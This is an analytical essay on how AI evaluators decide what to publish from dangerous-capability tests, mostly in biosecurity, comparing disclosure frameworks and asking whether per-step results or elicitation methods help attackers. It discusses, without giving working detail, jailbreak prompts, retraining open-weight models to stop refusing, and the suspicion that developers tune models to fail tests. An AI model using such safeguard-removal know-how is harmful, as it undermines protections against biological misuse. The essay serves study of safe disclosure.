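The items in an evaluation report differ greatly in how much they could help an attacker, but people who argue for caution or openness mostly treat the report as a single thing to publish or hold back. Suppose a system card gives a model's score on a virology test, the margin of error on that score, and the exact wording of a prompt that got the model to stop refusing. Readers need the margin of error to tell whether one model really beat another, and it is no use to an attacker. An attacker could use the prompt straight away, and most readers can understand the score without it.

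Leaving out one item can reverse the decision about whether to publish a report. With the cautious inputs from the earlier example, a report raises the average attacker's chance of success by 0.05 percentage points, and the safeguards it leads to lower that chance by 0.02 points, so publishing everything does more harm than good. If the prompt accounts for 90% of the harm but only 10% of the benefit, the report without the prompt raises the chance by 0.005 points and the safeguards lower it by 0.018 points. The evaluators should then publish everything except the prompt.

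Deciding item by item works only if evaluators can tell which items are hazardous, and if harmless items stay harmless when combined. Several organisations have written procedures for making these decisions, mostly for biology.

### The Frontier Model Forum's three tiers

In 2025 the Frontier Model Forum sorted the contents of a biological evaluation into three tiers, based on discussions with experts and the views of its member companies. The tier of some items can change depending on the result.

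| Tier | Who sees it | What it contains |
|---|---|---|
| Public | Anyone | Research question; field of biology; outline of the method; participants' backgrounds; models tested\*; example tasks\*; method of analysis\*; main findings\*; methods and results for public benchmarks; limitations |
| Trusted networks | Government agencies, trusted researchers, other developers, key vendors | Full threat models\*; detailed methods; detailed interpretation of results\*; ways of enhancing the model\* |
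| Private | The developer and, where appropriate, government agencies | Specific vulnerabilities\*; data used to train the model for biology tests; private test sets |

A threat model describes who might attack and how. The public can learn in general terms what worried the evaluators, but only trusted contacts see the full version. If the potential attack is very severe, the Forum would withhold most of the threat model even from them.

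Eight of the 18 items carry an asterisk. An example question is normally published with the name of the virus blacked out, but if the question itself contains hazardous information, only trusted contacts or the private group should see it. Evaluators may share a vulnerability more widely once the developer has fixed it, or after a set period such as 12 months. Before then, they can tell trusted contacts that a vulnerability exists, as long as they don't identify the model or the method.

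A time limit suits a chatbot on a company's own servers, because the company can fix every copy at once. If an open-weight model has the same flaw, the copies people have already downloaded will probably still have it after 12 months.

The rules on naming models are harder to apply. The Forum would name a model that is already publicly available, because outside security experts could then help with the problem. But it tells evaluators not to publish which model has an exploitable weakness that could significantly increase biological risk. A released model with such a weakness falls under both rules, and the Forum doesn't explain which takes priority.

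Some experts want more openness when a developer claims that its model lacks a dangerous ability. Outsiders need evidence to check the claim, and if it is true, there should be little to hide. If the model has crossed a danger threshold, researchers may publish little beyond an overall level of risk. Each choice is sensible by itself, but together they give the public the least evidence about the most dangerous models. A developer whose reports suddenly became shorter would also signal that it had found a dangerous ability. It could avoid this by always withholding the same items, but then it would withhold harmless details about weak models too.

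The experts disagreed about whether evaluators should publish their elicitation methods. Many wanted them published. Readers need the methods to interpret a score, since a model that failed after two hours of simple prompting might have passed after six weeks of specialist work. Other researchers need them to reproduce the result. Others worried that publishing the methods could draw malicious users' attention to dangerous abilities and help them misuse the model. Because the experts didn't agree enough to make the methods public, the Forum assigned them to trusted networks.

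As a compromise, it also suggested publishing the number of hours spent and the general approach, such as giving the model tools. Hours are an imperfect measure, because a skilled team can achieve more in a day than an inexperienced one in a month. A developer could add better evidence by running the same set-up on a public coding benchmark, where readers can compare the score with other people's.

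### STREAM and the use of an outside witness

McCaslin and colleagues began with the opposite problem, that developers publish too little for anyone to judge their tests. Their STREAM checklist has 28 criteria, some of which apply only to certain kinds of test. The criteria cover the threat, how the test was built and graded, elicitation, the model's scores, comparison with human performance, and the conclusions. A developer gets one point for each criterion it meets and half a point for each it partly meets.

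Under many of the criteria, developers should report routine scientific details, such as the number of questions, who checked the answer key, how many times they ran the test, and how far the graders agreed. It is hard to see how an attacker could use any of this. While drafting the standard, McCaslin and colleagues also changed or dropped criteria that the specialists they consulted considered too sensitive.

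Other criteria do involve hazardous material. For example, developers should print at least one question with an answer, but they may black out large parts of it if readers can still see how complex the task is. McCaslin and colleagues wrote a sample that omits the pathogen and the laboratory steps but shows how many steps there were and roughly how long the description was. A note places the question at the 54th percentile for difficulty. Without that information, a developer could choose an unusually easy question to make the test look harmless, or an unusually hard one to make its model look impressive.

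If even a redacted version is too sensitive, the developer can show the details to an independent body, such as a government AI institute, and include a statement from that body in the report. The developer then loses no points for leaving the details out. Readers would want the details in order to judge whether the elicitation was thorough, so a statement confirming that it was is more useful to them than one confirming only that the body received the details.

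STREAM favors publishing more about elicitation than the Forum does. For full marks, a developer must publish detailed methods, including how it designed its prompts, examples of them if possible, and the limits it set on computing time. It can leave out methods that would help attackers undermine safeguards, as long as a third party has seen them. Both schemes would therefore keep working methods for defeating safeguards out of public reports. They differ on prompts and software that improve a model's performance without affecting its refusals, which STREAM would make public and the Forum would mostly restrict.

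A developer can get full marks on STREAM for a careful account of a badly designed test, because the purpose is to let readers spot the flaws. STREAM also covers only benchmarks. McCaslin and colleagues expect many of the criteria to carry over to red-teaming, but red-teaming evaluators produce notes on which attacks worked, so deciding what to omit is probably harder.

### RAND's forms and risk matrix

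By the time evaluators write a report, they may already have produced information they wish they hadn't. The procedure in the RAND working paper *Living Framework and Guidelines for Information Disclosure in Biosecurity* therefore starts when researchers propose a project. RAND's Meselson Center, which works on biological threats, designed the procedure for its own research, including research on AI in biology. It tried out the procedure's questions in a tabletop exercise and on real RAND projects.

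Researchers answer 26 questions on two forms. They submit the first, which has ten questions, with the project proposal. The opening question is whether the project is likely to discover a new kind of information hazard, create a new instance of a known kind, or make an existing hazard worse. If not, they can skip the follow-up questions. Otherwise they describe the information, who could misuse it, how severe the harm might be, and how they would reduce the risk. They also list the benefits of the work, including benefits unrelated to security that would be lost if the work were kept secret.

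The second form has 16 questions. Researchers complete it within eight weeks of starting the project and no later than its midpoint, when they have a better idea of what they will find. Four questions are about the likelihood of harm, answered from 1 (almost no chance) to 5 (almost certain), and four are about the consequences, answered from 1 (negligible) to 5 (catastrophic). Researchers repeat both forms at the end of the project, before they publish, to catch unexpected hazards. RAND estimates that the first form usually takes less than half an hour and the second about an hour, which is very little time for a study that may last months.

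To reach a recommendation, the researchers average each set of four scores, convert the averages to what RAND calls anchored scores, and find the matching cell in a five-by-five matrix. Each cell belongs to one of four groups:

- Low risk: go ahead without restrictions.
- Intermediate risk: do the research and publish the results without hazardous details.
- High risk: do the research but share the results only with people who need to know.
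- Critical risk: do not do the research.

In RAND's example, a study scores 3 for likelihood and 2 for consequence. That puts it in the intermediate group, so the researchers should publish the results without the method or any sensitive datasets. The bird flu board gave much the same advice in 2011, but the researchers in RAND's example would have started thinking about disclosure before doing the experiments.

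RAND warns that matrices of this kind handle rare catastrophes badly. Probabilities of 0.01% and 1% both get the lowest likelihood score. If the attack would kill ten million people, the expected deaths are 1,000 in the first case and 100,000 in the second, yet both studies fall in the same cell. RAND recommends especially careful judgement here, possibly including a direct calculation of expected harm. But that calculation needs a probability that nobody can measure, so it shows the uncertainty without reducing it. The matrix's weakness with rare catastrophes is serious if, as the cautious view holds, a few very bad outcomes account for most of the expected harm.

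Averaging can also hide a problem, because answers of 5, 1, 1 and 1 have the same average as four answers of 2, even though the 5 might be the one that matters. The scores are therefore most useful for making researchers explain their reasoning to someone else, and managers are supposed to read the written answers as well as the numbers.

For difficult cases, managers can convene what RAND calls an independent review entity, or Biosecurity Review Board. It includes RAND staff and outside specialists, and it can recommend full publication, redaction, restricted sharing or no publication. The managers decide whether to convene it and whether to follow its advice, so it gives researchers a second opinion but little protection if the managers themselves want to publish something risky or hide something embarrassing.

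### SecureBio's rules and the AEF-1 standard

Outside evaluators have a different problem. The developer whose model they test may want to influence what they publish. SecureBio, which tests models for several companies before release, set out its rules in *Principles and Practices for Model Assessment* (2026). These rules build on AEF-1, a standard that SecureBio helped write as a member of the AI Evaluator Forum, a network of independent evaluation groups.

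SecureBio describes AEF-1 as covering five subjects: access to models, conflicts of interest, control over the analysis, openness about methods and results, and the protection of sensitive information. The first four affect how much readers can trust a redacted report. For example, SecureBio asks for versions of a model without safety filters or safety training, and tells readers which versions it got. It also discloses whether the company paid for the work and refuses funding that depends on the results.

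SecureBio withholds information that it considers hazardous. To decide what is hazardous, it checks whether the material is in the "refusal set" of BioTIER, a biosecurity benchmark, consults people from universities, civil society and governments, or does both. A fixed list makes decisions more consistent, and consultation can catch hazards missing from the list.

Developers see SecureBio's report before publication and can point out confidential business information for removal. They have no authority to delete results for showing that the model performed badly or for looking unfavourable. If SecureBio leaves something out, it also states whether the omission materially affects the conclusions, which most readers will want to know. Someone who learns that the missing text is a list of virus names, and that it doesn't change the conclusion, can usually stop worrying about it.

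SecureBio does not promise to say whether it removed a passage because it was hazardous or because it contained intellectual property. The reason matters because outsiders may accept secrecy that prevents an attack but object to secrecy that protects a company's commercial interests. However, SecureBio can publish its own report alongside the developer's, so the developer doesn't control the only public account.

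SecureBio also withholds some information from AI developers. It gives them overall scores on its private tests but no answer keys, so they can't train a model to answer particular questions. It keeps another set of questions that it shares with nobody, and compares a model's scores on the two sets to detect whether the model was trained on the test.

### What developers and governments say about their omissions

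Developers' public commitments leave them a lot of discretion. In 2025, according to McCaslin and colleagues, Anthropic promised to release key information about its evaluations "not including sensitive details". That wording leaves open what counts as sensitive. OpenAI promised to describe the scope of its tests, its capability evaluations and its reasons for releasing a model, along with anything else that was decisive. This last promise is more demanding, because a developer that relied on a test would have to disclose something about it.

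In *What information should AI evaluators share?*, the Canadian AI Safety Institute, a government body, recommends that evaluators be as open as possible by default but withhold three kinds of material: datasets with dangerous content, findings from adversarial tests that could help attackers, and test questions that might end up in a model's training data. It suggests that evaluators who can't publish a dataset explain how they built and checked it, and perhaps write artificial examples. Instead of publishing a working jailbreak, a method of getting past a model's safeguards, they can send it to the developer or to a trusted government institute.

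Anthropic was describing its own practice, while the Canadian institute was advising evaluators in general, so neither statement shows how often either organization withholds something. Still, the Canadian advice is more useful to a reader who finds a gap in a report, because it gives possible reasons for the gap. One reason, unrelated to misuse, is that if a model has trained on a test's questions, its score no longer shows how it would handle new ones. The institute thinks evaluators may have to withhold a large proportion of their questions to prevent this, even if the questions are about a harmless subject such as grammar.

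UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, called the Canadian article "a case for maximum transparency". The Frontier Model Forum starts from the opposite default and would share information more widely only when there is high confidence that doing so is safe. Either default is compatible with judging each item separately. Suppose evaluators can't tell whether the number of attempts a model needed on a biology task would help an attacker. Evaluators following the Forum's default would keep the number within a trusted network, while those following the Canadian default would favour publishing it. The two are much closer on jailbreaks, where the Canadian institute would withhold any feature of a test that could assist malicious actors.

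The Canadian institute belongs to an international network of government evaluators. After one of the network's discussions, UK AISI reported that what to share "remains an open question".

A working group set up in 2026 avoids much of the problem by restricting what its members may discuss. According to NTI's *AIxBio Technical Working Group on Evaluation Practice* (2026), it brings together evaluators from China, the European Union, the United Kingdom and the United States. They may discuss only information that is already lawfully public, and only in general terms. They may not discuss exact prompts, jailbreaks, weaknesses of particular models or laboratory troubleshooting advice, even though the participants are invited specialists.

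These rules let rivals cooperate without trusting one another with anything dangerous. They also prevent the group from comparing the unpublished elicitation methods that may explain why two evaluators got different results. But some causes of disagreement are harmless to discuss. For example, NTI notes that changing a model's reasoning effort from "max" to "high" can affect its score, and evaluators don't always report the setting. The group plans a reporting template, which could fix such omissions without revealing hazardous details.

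### Reviewers can miss what the authors missed

Researchers can't report a hazard they haven't noticed. The scientists who wrote the toxic-molecule paper would presumably have answered no to the opening question on RAND's first form before they first thought of misuse. Their managers would still have had to agree, but people who work in the same place and field may well think the same way.

A reviewer helps less the more they think like a paper's authors. Suppose the authors and the reviewer each miss 20% of hazards. If their mistakes are independent, both will miss only 4%. If similar training makes the reviewer miss 60% of the hazards the authors missed, both will miss 12%. A reviewer from another field would probably be more useful than a second one from the same laboratory. RAND's option of bringing in outside specialists helps for this reason, as does SecureBio's practice of consulting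 people in government and civil society. RAND also encourages institutions to consider publishing anonymised summaries of past decisions, so that others can learn about hazards they would have overlooked.

Combinations of items are harder to judge, because a reviewer who checks the pieces of Lewis and colleagues' puzzle one at a time may approve them all. The Canadian institute asks evaluators to consider what readers could infer from the information they share, which covers combinations within one report. Spotting combinations across several organisations' reports requires a reviewer who sees all the reports. A government institute could do this if every developer sent it the details they withheld, but it would then hold an unusually valuable collection of secrets.

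### Restricted information can leak

The tiers depend on people in a trusted network keeping what they learn to themselves. One expert RAND consulted doubted that even governments could ensure this, saying that the spread of information is very difficult to control once a government receives it, including when officials share it only with those who need to know.

The risk of a leak grows quickly with the number of recipients. If each recipient independently has a 1% chance of leaking a document in a given year, the chance of at least one leak is about 5% with five recipients and about 40% with 50. Two of the groups on the Forum's list, "other AI developers" and "trusted members of the research community", could easily include more than 50 people.

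The Forum's answer is to keep the most sensitive material within smaller groups. For example, the people who can fix a vulnerability need its details, but others can manage with a general description. Publishing vulnerabilities after they are fixed also shortens the time in which a leak would do harm. A leak is usually no worse than publishing the same information at the start, and several years of secrecy could give defenders time to prepare. But a leaked file marked as too dangerous to publish might attract more attention than the same facts would have in a technical appendix.

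Restricted sharing also needs a legal route and someone willing to run it, and the bird flu board had neither. AI evaluators are better placed than the virologists were, because government institutes and an industry forum could now act as intermediaries. Legal limits still apply. SecureBio takes advice on export controls, and NTI's participants remain responsible for obeying their own countries' laws.

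### Developers can use hazard as an excuse

A developer can call a result hazardous when it is only embarrassing. McCaslin and colleagues note that companies in other industries have concealed safety problems. Volkswagen manipulated emissions tests on its diesel cars, and Merck obscured worrying data about its painkiller Vioxx for five years. Unlike those companies, an AI developer can plausibly argue that publishing its data would help terrorists, and outsiders can't test that argument without seeing the material.

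The Forum's tiers leave room for this kind of abuse, partly because they combine security and commercial reasons for withholding material. Its reasons for keeping some training data private include misuse and "proprietary concerns", and the trusted-network tier includes methods that are merely proprietary. A company may have good reasons to protect a test that it paid to develop. But readers should know when that is the reason, since commercial secrecy is no evidence that the missing material is dangerous.

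SecureBio's ban on deletions that hide poor results addresses the problem when an outside group writes the report. When the developer writes it, STREAM provides a similar check by requiring the developer to show the withheld material to someone outside the company before it can claim credit for a complete report. Both measures depend on the outsider being willing to contradict the company. The Frontier Model Forum supports third-party assessments to build confidence in safety claims, but only "where appropriate". The standards described here are also voluntary, so a developer can avoid a critical reviewer by not asking for one.

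Money can also weaken a reviewer's independence. SecureBio asks companies to cover the costs of some assessments, though it discloses the payments and never lets them depend on the outcome. An evaluator that wants to be hired again may still be reluctant to accuse a client of hiding something. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* proposes that the leading companies pay into a common fund, because philanthropic support has been unpredictable and too small. This would make evaluators less dependent on any one company. However, the Frontier Model Forum would start the fund, and the Forum's members are the companies whose models need testing, so evaluators would still need protection from the industry as a whole.

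## Does a failed task show attackers where they need help?

If an evaluation report lists the tasks a model failed and passed, attackers might learn which parts of a project need a human expert and which they can leave to the model. In particular, the failures might reveal the project's bottleneck, the step that most limits its chance of success. How much this helps depends mainly on what the attacker already knows.

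### An example with three steps

Suppose an attacker has to complete all three steps of a project. With a model's help, the attacker has an 80% chance of completing the easy step, 50% for the middle step and 10% for the hard step. If the steps are independent, the chance of completing the project is 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.1, or 4%. The attacker can afford one expert, who would raise the chance of completing any one step to 80%.

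| Step the expert works on | Chance of completing the project |
|---|---|
| None | 4% |
| Easy | 4% |
| Middle | 6.4% |
| Hard | 32% |

An attacker who picks a step at random has a 14% chance on average. A report that correctly identifies the hard step raises this by 18 percentage points, to 32%. The report adds nothing if the attacker already knew which step was hard.

Many attackers would have some idea of where they need help but not be certain. If an attacker's own guess is right 60% of the time, and the wrong guesses are split evenly between the other two steps, the attacker has a 21% chance of success without the report, and the report adds 11 points. A misleading report that points to the middle step leaves the attacker with a 6.4% chance, which is worse than choosing at random.

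An expert helps most at the step whose chance of success they multiply by the most, which isn't always the step with the lowest chance. In the example, the expert multiplies the chance of the hard step by eight and that of the middle step by only 1.6. But suppose the hard step depends on manual skill that the attacker has to practise, so that advice raises its chance only from 10% to 15%. The expert would then help more at the middle step. Attackers can't learn from a list of failures how much an expert could improve each step.

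An evaluator also usually measures what the model can do, but an attacker needs to know what they could do with the model and everything else available to them. A person may learn from a video what a chatbot can't explain. In the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues, both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any other resource, including each of the models.

A list of passes could help an attacker by reducing the number of accomplices they need. With one expert on the middle step and another on the hard step, the chance of completing the project is 51%. If each expert has a 20% chance of going to the police, the chance that neither does is 64%, so the overall chance falls to 33%. If a model can do the middle step as well as the expert, the attacker needs only one accomplice and the overall chance rises to 41%.

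Attackers could find out where a model fails by trying it themselves, but novices often can't tell a good answer from a bad one. Published results could show them which kinds of answer to trust. This may be a more realistic use of the results than deciding which expert to hire, since most would-be attackers probably can't hire one.

### The RAND and OpenAI studies of 2024

The first controlled studies used models that are long out of date, but they show how evaluators began handling this kind of detail. In *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks*, a RAND report, Mouton, Lucas and Guest (2024) asked teams to play attackers and write a plan. The main comparison had 12 teams of three people, spread over four scenarios. Four teams had only the internet, and eight also had one of two chatbots. Teams had seven weeks, and each person could work up to 80 hours. Eight experts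 then scored the plans from 1 to 9.

Teams with a chatbot averaged 3.30 and teams without one averaged 3.52, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.64). No plan was a sound basis for an attack.

Mouton and colleagues divided the scores into only two parts, biology and operations, which are much too broad to identify the specific step where an attacker needs help. The average biology score was 3.38 with a chatbot and 4.13 without, and the average operations score was 3.38 with a chatbot and 3.06 without. Neither difference was statistically significant, so an attacker could not reliably infer from them that chatbots were bad at biology or good at operations. Mouton and colleagues also kept the models anonymous and removed the wording that had got past the models' refusals.

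They would have liked more detailed scores for scientific reasons. Two plans can both get a 4 for biology because of different flaws, so scoring the parts separately makes evaluators more likely to notice if a model helps with one part. Evaluators can still collect detailed scores and publish only the averages.

The study did suggest to attackers that careful reading of published research helps, though it didn't point to a specific step where they need help. An additional team, chosen for its experience with chatbots, produced the highest-scoring plan, and Mouton and colleagues attribute this mostly to such reading and not to the model. The plan's lead may be exaggerated, because only four experts scored it and it didn't go through the group discussion that lowered the other scores by about half a point.

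OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) describes a study of 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 people with at least one university biology course. Half of each group had only the internet, and the other half also had GPT-4. The biologists' version answered dangerous questions without refusing. Everyone did five written tasks, one for each stage of a biological attack. On a 10-point scale, GPT-4 raised average accuracy by 0.88 for the biologists and 0.25 for the students. After OpenAI corrected for the number of comparisons, neither increase was statistically significant.

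OpenAI published scores for each stage, which are much closer to a list of passes and failures than RAND's two categories are. It named two stages at which GPT-4 brought the students up to the biologists' baseline. If that finding were reliable, it would suggest where an attacker could do without a biologist. But each group had only 25 people, so the results for a single stage are very uncertain.

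The stage scores are also a poor guide because OpenAI based each task on a different biological agent and process. It did this so that no participant would learn how to carry out a complete attack. A low score at one stage might therefore reflect the agent OpenAI happened to choose for it, which made the published scores less useful to readers who wanted to find the weakest step in any one project.

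OpenAI released data from the study and printed one task and a few grading criteria as examples, but withheld the full list of tasks and the grading rubric. It concluded that access to a laboratory and expertise were more likely to be the bottleneck than information. An attacker could not learn from such a general conclusion which expertise to look for.

Walsh (2024) argued in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that both studies were too limited for their findings to be conclusive. He was warning policymakers, but the same limitations would have made the results an unreliable guide for attackers.

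Most developers have published less than OpenAI. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (Vaccaro, Song and colleagues, 2026) lists nine public evaluations of how much models help people with harmful tasks. It marks data as available only for OpenAI's evaluation, and its authors found no numerical result for four of the others. The danger from a detailed list of failures therefore lies mostly in what evaluators might publish in future.

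### The laboratory trial

Hong and colleagues published the most detailed results of this kind. The novices in their trial worked alone on five laboratory tasks over eight weeks. They received no instructions and had to choose their own supplies from an inventory that included irrelevant items. The group with AI models used versions without the usual safety filters. Four of the 77 people in that group (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 who had only the internet (6.6%).

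So few people finished that the main result showed little about where the models had helped. Hong and colleagues therefore divided four of the tasks into 22 steps and reported how many people in each group completed each step. The group with models was ahead at 21 of the 22. Anyone can read these results and see where novices tend to get stuck, with or without a model.

Hong and colleagues made this safe mainly by choosing tasks that used harmless materials and had no chemical or biological connection to each other, so a participant who completed them all would not have made anything dangerous. An advisory board of specialists in biosecurity, virology and national security considered the risks of publishing and approved the paper. This approach lets evaluators publish much more, but it doesn't entirely remove the bottleneck problem, because the tasks were chosen to resemble the steps of a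 dangerous project.

The results surprised specialists, which is the best evidence that attackers can learn something new from such a list. In a separate forecasting study, experts and skilled forecasters had predicted that 12% of the internet group and 27% of the group with models would complete the core tasks. Two of the tasks were much harder than experts and pilot tests had suggested. Another was much easier than expected, although people usually learn it from an experienced colleague. If specialists misjudged which tasks were hard for novices, an amateur attacker probably would too.

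Attackers have misjudged their own weak points before. Transformer quotes David Manheim, founder of a research group on long-term risks, on the Aum Shinrikyo cult, which attacked the Tokyo subway in 1995. The cult made a chemical weapon but had not worked out how to use it effectively. The attack killed 14 people and could have killed many more.

Attackers can also find the hard step by trying and failing. But someone stuck on an early step learns nothing about the later ones, and repeated attempts cost money and may attract attention. A published list of hard steps could save an attacker much of the time spent on those attempts.

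The trial is still an imperfect guide to a real project. Participants chose which tasks to work on, some tasks opened late, and others opened only after a participant had completed an earlier one. Hong and colleagues therefore can't fully separate a task's difficulty from its timing. They also provided the laboratory and materials, so if getting those is the main obstacle, their results don't show it.

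### The computer-based study

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* gives results for eight sets of tasks, mostly grouped by subject and type of question. The 4.16 figure quoted earlier is an odds ratio, and accuracy rose from about 5% to a little over 17%. Novices with models did better on seven of the eight sets. On the Virology Capabilities Test, for example, they scored 27.7%, compared with 5.1% for novices without models and 22.2% for experts who had only the internet.

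These averages show which subjects models help novices with, but a set of virology questions can draw on many steps of many projects. An attacker would learn that models are good at virology questions in general, but not which step of a particular plan still needs an expert. The paper leaves out operational detail to avoid revealing this. It acknowledges an attention hazard, since it tells people that a natural barrier to dangerous work is now lower, but argues that hiding this would leave governments and developers unprepared.

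A reader could easily misinterpret the result on the one set where models didn't help. Novices with models scored 53.4%, and those without scored 58.2%. The researchers had given both groups the published paper on which the task was based, so the models had much less to add. They had also accidentally left a required section out of the participants' instructions. An attacker who saw only the scores might conclude that models are no use for that kind of work and hire an expert to do something a model could have done.

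### Openness about what models can't do

The Frontier Model Forum reports the view that claims that a model cannot do something warrant more openness. The bottleneck argument seems to conflict with this view, because the evidence for such a claim is a set of failed tasks.

Both views can be right because they concern different levels of detail. In the three-step example, a developer could announce that its model failed one of the three steps but not say which one. An attacker who reads this still has to choose a step at random and has a 14% chance of success. If the developer names the step, the chance rises to 32%, but the public learns little more about the model's overall ability.

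Outsiders do need other details to judge a claim of inability, especially how large an effect the study could have missed. Evaluators can publish these details without identifying any step of the task. Mouton and colleagues could have detected a difference of about one point on their nine-point scale, but they would have needed a sample ten times larger to detect the 0.22 points they observed. Hong and colleagues had only about a 36% chance of detecting a model that doubled the odds of completing the core tasks. Vaccaro and colleagues want evaluators to set acceptable limits in advance and test whether an effect falls within them, instead of treating the lack of a significant difference as proof of safety.

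Publishing a model's failures becomes riskier as the model gets closer to passing every task. A developer can be very open about a model that fails them all, because the results don't single out any step as the bottleneck. If the model passes nine tasks and fails one, the results show what an attacker still needs. That is also when the developer is most likely to rely on the remaining failure to argue that the model is safe.

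In such a case the developer could publish the number of failures and show the failed task to an outside reviewer. The reviewer would need to check that an attacker couldn't avoid the step, for example by buying something that the test's designers assumed they would have to make. The public can't check this without knowing the step, so it would have to trust the reviewer.

A broad account of a failure can still inform readers without telling them where the errors were. Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* reports Anthropic's finding that its Mythos and Opus models helped biologists with doctorates write better plans for complex virology experiments, but that every plan contained critical errors that would have made it fail.

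### How long a list of failures stays useful

Models improve quickly, so a list of what they can't do may soon be out of date. Four new frontier models with better biological abilities came out in the six months Hong and colleagues took to publish their results. Joe Torres, one of the senior authors, told Hindustan Times that these models seemed less likely to give the plausible but wrong answers that had misled participants in the trial. His group has planned a follow-up trial for later in 2026, but even newer models may be out by the time it publishes.

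Scores on the Virology Capabilities Test have also risen, from 44% for o3 to between 55% and 61% for the latest models about a year later.

An outdated list can mislead an attacker. Suppose a new model raises the chance of completing the hard step from 10% to 80%. The attacker now has a 32% chance of completing the project without an expert. If they followed the old list, they would assign an expert to the hard step and gain nothing, whereas assigning the expert to the middle step would raise their chance to 51%. The old list is now harmless only because the model provides the help that the attacker once needed from an expert, which is a much bigger problem than the list.

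Some failures go out of date faster than others. In one of the laboratory tasks, models often gave participants incorrect technical information, a kind of mistake that newer models tend to make less often. A better chatbot helps much less when someone lacks manual skill or a trained eye, so failures of that kind could remain a useful guide for attackers for years, at least until machines can do the work.

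This limits how much evaluators can achieve by delaying publication. A developer can fix a flaw in a safeguard during a delay, but waiting a year doesn't make a difficult laboratory technique easier, so the list would still be about as useful to an attacker.

Old results might become more useful if people learn to extrapolate from them. Vaccaro and colleagues propose a statistical model that would use past human trials to estimate how much a new AI model helps people, based on its benchmark scores. They suggest this because trials take months and developers release new models much faster. If the method works, defenders could get a warning before anyone runs a new trial. Attackers could make the same estimate if the trial results and benchmark scores were public, but an estimate for a whole project would still not show them which step was hardest.

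### What evidence would settle the question

None of these studies tested whether reading the results helps anyone choose where to get help. Researchers could test this with a harmless project of several steps. Half of the participants would read how an earlier group had done at each step, and the other half would read only that group's overall success rate. Before starting the project, each participant would choose one step on which to get a few hours of help from an expert. The researchers would then compare which steps each half chose and how many people in each half completed the project.

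Such an experiment would be practical if the effect were as large as in the three-step example. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in success from 14% to 32%, researchers would need about 85 people in each group, not many more than Hong and colleagues had. If people without the step-by-step results guessed the hard step 60% of the time, the difference would be smaller and each group would need about 265 people.

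A study that recorded only which step people choose would cost much less. If 60% choose the hard step without the detailed results and 90% choose it with them, about 30 people in each group would be enough. This version would show whether people learned anything from the list, but not whether the expert's help led to success.

The participants should include novices and people with relevant training. If only the novices chose better after reading the results, evaluators would have to decide how much to worry about attackers with little training, who may be more numerous but are less able to use an expert's help. If neither group chose better, evaluators could safely publish far more detail about failed tasks than most do now. If both groups chose much better, evaluators would have a strong reason to publish only totals and keep the results for individual steps within a trusted network.

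## Do published methods of drawing out a model's abilities help attackers?

A model's score on a dangerous capability evaluation depends partly on how hard the evaluators worked to draw out its abilities. In August 2025 OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model, which scored zero on a set of long questions about biological threats because it refused to answer them. OpenAI also trained a copy to stop refusing and to make better use of web searches. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) reports that the copy did better than human experts, who scored about 20%.

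Attackers could retrain the model too, so the retrained copy's score is a better measure of the danger than the original model's. Readers need to know something about how the copy was retrained before they can trust its score, but that information could also help someone repeat the retraining.

### Why the effort matters

The evaluation group METR (2024), formerly ARC Evals, explains in its guidelines on elicitation that evaluators who test a model as is can underestimate the danger. A thief or an employee could retrain a closed model, and ordinary users will try prompts that the evaluators never thought of. Outsiders may also suspect that the developer adjusted the model to fail the test's specific tasks, which is less likely to work if the evaluators try hard to get the model to succeed.

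METR divides a model's failures by how easily someone could fix them. Some are "spurious", such as a refusal, a badly formatted answer or a bug in the testing software. METR wants evaluators to fix these or count the attempts as successes. Other failures are "real", for instance when the model misunderstands a difficult concept and there is no obvious remedy. There are also trade-offs, where a change that helps with one kind of task would cause problems with another.

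Suppose a model fails 60 of 100 tasks, but 40 of those failures come from easily fixed problems with the test rather than a lack of ability. The evaluators would report a score of 40%, but an attacker who fixed those problems could get up to 80%. A reader who knows only the score can't tell whether the model is weak or the test was careless.

Outside evaluators sometimes can't get past a model's refusals. The nonprofit SaferAI couldn't finish a hacking benchmark on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 because the model refused so often, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*. GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, refused none of the hacking or biology tasks in the same evaluation. The Opus result shows that the model's safeguards worked against SaferAI, but not what the model could do without them.

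### How much detail to publish

Evaluators can describe their elicitation in anything from one sentence to a complete set of files.

| What they publish | What readers can judge | What an attacker could save |
|---|---|---|
| Hours and computing cost | Whether the effort matched that of a serious attacker | Almost no work, but a low figure shows that the method is affordable |
| General approach, such as extra training or web access | Whether the evaluators overlooked an obvious method | Some of the time needed to choose an approach |
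| Full settings, including prompts and number of attempts | Whether a mistake in the set-up lowered the score | Trial and error, mostly on the same model |
| Training data | Whether the training suited the test or gave away its answers | Expert work in writing and collecting material |
| Working code | Whether the evaluators did what they described | Most of the programming, and some of the need for skill |

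The first two rows are enough for most readers to recognise a weak test. The full settings matter mainly to specialists who want to find errors or repeat the work. Training data and code help those specialists even more, but they also help attackers the most, because attackers who have them need less labour and expertise.

Even a cost figure can sometimes do harm. Gopal and colleagues estimated that retraining Llama 2 cost $200, which showed readers that almost anyone could afford it. A figure of several million dollars would probably discourage most readers.

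A very detailed report can describe fairly weak elicitation. Meta's *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) covers an open-weight model for writing software. It gives the settings for that model and three others, the two tools they could use in hacking challenges, the number of attempts (ten) and the time limit for each (15 minutes). But Meta did not retrain any of the models to be more dangerous, because it assumed an attacker who was not an expert in developing language models. Meta noticed that gpt-oss-120b sometimes offered general advice on a hacking challenge instead of attempting it, which may have lowered that model's score.

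Meta's openness let readers see this weakness and probably helped attackers very little. The models' own developers had already recommended the main settings or used them in official reports. Meta also did not publish the biology tests closest to real weapons work.

### OpenAI's worst-case test

OpenAI did roughly the opposite with gpt-oss, using much stronger elicitation and publishing less about it. Wallace and colleagues wanted to know how dangerous a determined attacker could make the model, and whether the result would be more dangerous than what people could already get elsewhere. They imagined an attacker with strong technical skills, specialised data and a computing budget of millions of dollars, who could retrain an existing model but not build a similar one from scratch.

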